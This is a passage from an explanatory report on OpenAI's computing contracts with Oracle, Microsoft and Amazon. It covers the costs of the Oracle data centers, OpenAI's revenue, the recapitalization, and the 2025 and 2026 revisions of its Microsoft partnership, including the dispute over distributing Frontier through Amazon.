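3. OpenAI uses the chips and pays Oracle for the computing power. From that income Oracle has to cover the rent, the debt, the chips and the electricity.

The developers differ from site to site. Crusoe is building Abilene, and Vantage Data Centers is building the Shackelford County campus.

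This arrangement spares OpenAI the cost of construction and most of the borrowing, which Oracle takes on instead. The same source told Reuters, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, that Oracle cannot end the New Mexico lease under any circumstances. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent and would have to find other customers for chips that lose value whenever Nvidia releases a new generation.

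### What the capacity costs

At $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, OpenAI would pay about $13 billion a year for each gigawatt of capacity, assuming all of it is available for all five years. If the sites open in stages during those five years, the effective price would be higher.

Electricity makes up only about 5 percent of that price. A gigawatt running continuously for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs about $700 million at 8 cents each, roughly what American factories pay. Most of the rest has to cover chips, buildings, interest and Oracle's profit. OpenAI's figures of two million chips in about five gigawatts work out to 400,000 chips per gigawatt, so OpenAI would pay around $33,000 a year per chip, or just under $4 an hour.

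At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $20 billion, a third of its average annual bill from Oracle. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

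Even at that pace, OpenAI could not pay Oracle $60 billion a year out of sales, and it also has to pay CoreWeave, Microsoft, Amazon and its own staff. The pace had not risen in two months, and EconoTimes puts OpenAI's quarterly performance nearly 20 percent below its internal projections. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgment that the company "remains far off from profitability". The large payments to Oracle were not due to begin until 2027, but unless OpenAI's revenue grows much further by then, it will need investors' money to meet them.

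Some contracts for computing power are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for a minimum amount whether or not it uses it. OpenAI and Oracle have not disclosed whether their contract works this way, or what happens to OpenAI's payments if a site opens late.

Oracle faces a different risk because it has to spend most of the money before OpenAI pays. In fiscal 2025, its revenue from all customers was $57.4 billion, less than OpenAI alone is supposed to pay in an average year. Oracle does not expect to take in more cash than it spends until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

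On November 20, 2026, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, after raising a final $20 billion in debt and equity. It also dismissed in advance any press reports to the contrary (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Part of the money is vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to their customer or let it pay later. Oracle's statement concerns its own ability to build the data centers, not OpenAI's ability to pay for them.

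### What OpenAI had received by late 2026

Abilene was the only new Oracle campus clearly in use by late November 2026. Crusoe had finished two of the eight buildings by March and was due to complete the other six by the end of the year. In its November statement, Oracle called the campus "nearly complete" and said OpenAI had trained its Astra-6 model there. When finished, Abilene will provide about an eighth of the 10 gigawatts promised in January 2025. The promise covered four years, and nearly half of that time has passed.

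OpenAI considered expanding the Abilene site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote in March 2026. He added that the company had more than half a dozen sites under development. Microsoft took the Abilene project instead. Crusoe is building two data centers for Microsoft beside OpenAI's eight, along with a 900-megawatt power plant. O'Brien puts the capacity of all ten data centers at 2.1 gigawatts.

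The partners in the joint venture announced at the White House argued for months over who would control the sites, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI then gave up the venture in practice and made separate agreements to lease capacity. SoftBank agreed to own and develop a data center in Texas that OpenAI would design and operate on a long lease. This is probably SoftBank's project in Milam County. Tom's Hardware seems to take it for the Abilene site, but Crusoe is building that one for Oracle.

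OpenAI also pulled back in Europe. It paused a British project and blamed regulation and energy prices, though Britain's AI minister said that only OpenAI's financing had changed. In Narvik, Norway, Microsoft took over a lease that OpenAI had planned to sign with the developer Nscale, and OpenAI will rent computing power there from Microsoft. One person involved told the Financial Times that Microsoft was the better tenant because it was more creditworthy.

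OpenAI is still expanding. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease is as large as the entire original Stargate promise, but it gave OpenAI no additional computing capacity in 2026.

One of Oracle's later campuses, in Shackelford County, Texas, was close to opening. Electricity had been the obstacle, because the site's existing permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what it needed, and Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months in the autumn of 2026. On November 19 the state approved 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. Oracle announced the next day that it expected the first racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips there within weeks.

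The New Mexico site is in more doubt. At 2.45 gigawatts, it could make up more than half of the 4.5-gigawatt contract. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis warned that problems supplying gas to the site's fuel cells could delay it by a year or two, according to *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews. *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (Rao, 2026) reports that local officials have also been slow to issue permits for the site's power supply.

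In September Oracle sent Blue Owl's developer a force majeure notice, which companies use to seek relief from a contract when events beyond their control interfere. Oracle was not trying to leave, but the notice would let it keep paying the lower rent it pays during construction for longer if the campus misses its planned opening in 2028. Blue Owl would still collect the full rent for the agreed number of years, but starting later. Oracle said publicly that the project "remains on our planned schedule".

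## How did the new suppliers change the bargaining between OpenAI and Microsoft?

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI could do without new servers from Microsoft more easily than a year earlier, which gave it more leverage, although most of Oracle's sites were still under construction. Microsoft kept some leverage because it still controlled several other things that OpenAI needed and that neither Oracle nor CoreWeave could supply.

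### What Microsoft could withhold

Compute had been Microsoft's most obvious source of power over OpenAI. The CMA found that controlling OpenAI's supply gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on the company. FTC staff, whose evidence ran to September 2024, warned that exclusivity and spending commitments could together make an AI developer a long-term customer of its cloud partner. Fees for moving data out of a cloud could add to the cost of leaving. The cloud companies risked less. One, which the staff did not name, wrote internally that it could resell the servers or use them itself if its AI partner ran out of money.

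Both regulators were describing OpenAI as it was before it signed most of its new contracts. The CMA did consider the January 2025 terms, and thought they might reduce Microsoft's ability to pressure OpenAI through compute. Later contracts reduced that ability further, but mainly for future capacity. Nearly all of OpenAI's spending on servers over the previous three years had gone to Microsoft, according to The Information, so OpenAI could not have quickly replaced the machines it was already using.

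The supply contracts did not change Microsoft's exclusivity on OpenAI's API, so a business that used Amazon or Google for computing still could not buy the API from them.

Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and some influence over OpenAI's choice of partners. According to the CMA, OpenAI approached Microsoft in the first half of 2023 about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's API instead. The CMA redacted much of this passage, so it is not certain that Microsoft blocked the project. Microsoft seems to have been content with OpenAI's separate deal with Apple.

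OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Deep News. Particle News puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion, so Microsoft's share would be about $2.6 billion. Microsoft couldn't threaten to withhold these payments, because OpenAI was the one making them, but it could offer to take a smaller share in return for something else.

Finally, Microsoft could refuse to approve changes to OpenAI's corporate structure. In 2025 this mattered more than anything else it held.

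### What OpenAI could withhold

Microsoft had built its AI products on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. He had worried about this since at least April 2022, when he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, a reference to the early PC partnership in which Microsoft outgrew its larger partner.

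Nadella had sounded more confident in November 2023, when he said in an interview quoted by FTC staff that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Those rights protected Microsoft if OpenAI collapsed, but were less useful if OpenAI kept making better models and stopped sharing them.

Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access to later models by declaring that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the board would have found this power hard to use. The AGI milestone was "loosely defined" (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so Microsoft could have disputed any declaration, and OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's servers during the dispute. The clause was probably more useful to OpenAI as a concession to offer in negotiations.

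With the new suppliers, OpenAI could also credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere. The threat was weak, though, because Microsoft had already decided that it did not want all of OpenAI's business.

Regulators gave OpenAI another way to put pressure on Microsoft. In December 2023 and May 2024, OpenAI told the CMA, the UK competition regulator, that Microsoft could not even materially influence its policy. In September 2024, while seeking new terms from Microsoft, OpenAI made a very different submission about Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its influence. The CMA's published decision omits most of the detail.

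### SoftBank's money and Microsoft's approval

Microsoft's approval right came with its first investment. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, lists the "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of OpenAI's limited partners. These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each partner's vote was proportional to the money it had invested, and Microsoft had invested 85 percent of the total.

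In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to recapitalize. It would convert its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and replace investors' capped profits with ordinary shares. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft had no board seat and "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but he confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered the recapitalization.

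In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI in two stages, with part of the money conditional on the conversion. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second stage would be worth up to $30 billion if OpenAI recapitalized by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise. Under these terms, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of the $30 billion without the conversion, although GeekWire writes that the funding could not proceed without it.

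In October 2024, OpenAI had already told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the restructuring to increase its influence. The CMA regarded Microsoft's right as an ordinary protection for an investor, but added that the way Microsoft may have used it was "consistent with a high degree of influence".

The new supply contracts strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position on OpenAI's recapitalization. OpenAI had promised to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year from 2027, several times its own revenue at the time, so it needed outside investors more than before. Its largest new investor wanted the recapitalization, and only Microsoft could approve it.

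On September 11, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 45 days to finish the terms. Much of the argument was over what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

Microsoft probably benefited from a low valuation of OpenAI because it was exchanging a capped claim on profits for a percentage of the company. The FTC staff cite a reported cap of $92 billion. As a rough illustration, a $92 billion claim would equal about half of a company worth $177 billion and about a quarter of one worth $353 billion. The memorandum gave Microsoft 32.5 percent, which new investment diluted to about 27 percent before the deal closed on October 28.

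SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion to OpenAI on December 26, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors supplied the rest of the funding.

### The agreement of October 28, 2025

OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of the new agreement with Microsoft the day the recapitalization closed.

| Subject | Earlier terms | Terms of October 28, 2025 |
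|---|---|---|
| New compute | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal; OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| Microsoft's financial interest | Capped claim on profits | Stake of about 27 percent, valued at about $135 billion |
| Licence to models and products | To 2030, excluding AGI | To 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Declaring AGI | Decision of OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it, but an independent panel must verify it |
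| API | Azure only | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| Products developed with other companies | Restricted | OpenAI may develop some; API products run only on Azure, others on any cloud |
| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Restricted | Allowed, alone or with partners |

Under the new agreement, the revenue share and API exclusivity would end if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But OpenAI's board could no longer decide on its own to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's models.

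OpenAI conceded more than Microsoft in this exchange. The right of first refusal was worth little to Microsoft, since it had let Oracle take the largest contracts. In return for giving up that right and approving the recapitalization, Microsoft got a very large order, two more years of access to OpenAI's models and protection from the AGI clause.

Some of Microsoft's gains were smaller than they looked. The $250 billion is revenue, not profit, and Microsoft has to build or rent the data centers before it can earn that money. Removing the cap on its returns also changed less than a comparison of $92 billion with $135 billion suggests. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave the $92 billion figure in a January 2023 memo to the board. According to GeekWire's report of the trial, a footnote provided for a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four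 years. OpenAI got the corporate structure it needed to raise money, and Microsoft could bargain with its consent to the conversion only once.

The new suppliers help explain why Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, but not the stake, the longer licence or the AGI panel. Those terms resulted more from OpenAI's need for Microsoft's approval.

### Amazon and the remaining dependence

OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon six days later. Companies seldom negotiate a deal of that size in a week, so the talks had probably begun while Microsoft still had its right of first refusal. Spread evenly over seven years, the contract comes to about $5.4 billion a year, less than a tenth of the average annual Oracle bill. The deal was still important because OpenAI could now buy from one of Microsoft's main cloud rivals without offering Microsoft the business first. Friar wrote in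 January 2026 that having several suppliers gave OpenAI "resilience and, critically, compute certainty".

OpenAI remained a very large Azure customer. Shortly before the October agreement, it expected to pay Microsoft about $135 billion of the $450 billion it had budgeted for servers through 2030. (Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was coincidentally valued at the same amount.) The new Azure commitment was nearly twice what OpenAI had expected to pay, but the companies published no timetable for it, and some payments may be due after 2030.

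A document that OpenAI gave prospective investors in March 2026 listed about $665 billion of compute commitments through 2030, according to Particle News. If OpenAI had to spend the whole $250 billion by then, Microsoft's share would be at least 38 percent, compared with 30 percent in the October forecast. If the payments run well into the 2030s, the share could be much lower.

The same document described Microsoft as the source of "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* (2026). OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. A spokesperson called the warning a standard legal risk factor, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. Such warnings are routine, but the description of how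 much Microsoft supplied was a statement of fact.

Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI too. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders, and Foley says this worried some market watchers because OpenAI was not yet profitable.

### The dispute over Frontier

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would invest $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions, according to BTW Media. OpenAI also expanded its existing Amazon contract by $100 billion over eight years, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

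Oracle and CoreWeave had only rented computers to OpenAI. Amazon would also sell an OpenAI product, Frontier, as its exclusive outside cloud distributor. Frontier is a platform on which businesses build and manage teams of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). Amazon's role as distributor conflicted with Microsoft's API exclusivity.

At first Microsoft and OpenAI denied any conflict. In their joint statement that day, they said their contract had always anticipated collaborations like this one. Azure would continue to host Frontier and all stateless API calls, and Microsoft would receive its share of revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds.

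Less than three weeks later, on March 18, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to Channel Africa's *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal*, the dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through Amazon when its contract required customers to reach its models through Azure. TechSpot reports that the dispute centered on a new system called the Stateful Runtime Environment. A stateful system keeps a record of earlier steps, so OpenAI and Amazon could perhaps have argued that the rule on stateless calls did not cover it.

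Microsoft thought OpenAI's arrangement with AWS might break the "spirit, if not the letter" of its agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Weighs Legal Action as OpenAI Deepens AWS Partnership*. An unnamed person at Microsoft said, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it."

Microsoft did not sue OpenAI. A lawsuit would have targeted its largest cloud customer, a company in which it held a stake of about 27 percent. The threat of a lawsuit may still have helped Microsoft get better terms for giving up its exclusivity.

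### The amendment of April 27, 2026

The companies settled the matter by revising their contract for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced that it could now sell all its products through any cloud. The products would still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft could not, or chose not to, support them. Microsoft kept its licence to 2032 but lost its exclusivity.

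In return, Microsoft got some money and certainty. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's technology. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of progress toward AGI, but only up to a fixed total. The Information put that cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At 20 percent, the payments would reach the cap once OpenAI had earned $190 billion in revenue.

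This time Microsoft conceded more, giving up the exclusivity that had made Azure the only large cloud selling OpenAI's API. Microsoft's shares fell about 3 percent that day.

Amazon's deal made the issue urgent, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to want this change regardless of who supplied its servers. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo after the deal that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". For many of them, that meant Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from different developers. She called demand through Amazon "frankly staggering", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft*. The memo was partly meant to persuade her own staff, but the complaint matches what the CMA had found a year earlier.

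Microsoft had its own reasons to loosen the partnership. David Berry, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that customers were using several AI suppliers to avoid depending on one, and that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI by working with Anthropic, an OpenAI rival. His colleague Wes Miller thought the amendment would also help with regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers.

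It is hard to separate these pressures from Amazon's influence, but buying compute elsewhere was clearly not enough to end Microsoft's API exclusivity. OpenAI had promised Oracle far more money than it had promised Amazon, yet Microsoft kept the exclusivity throughout 2025. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity only after OpenAI found a supplier that also wanted to sell OpenAI's products.
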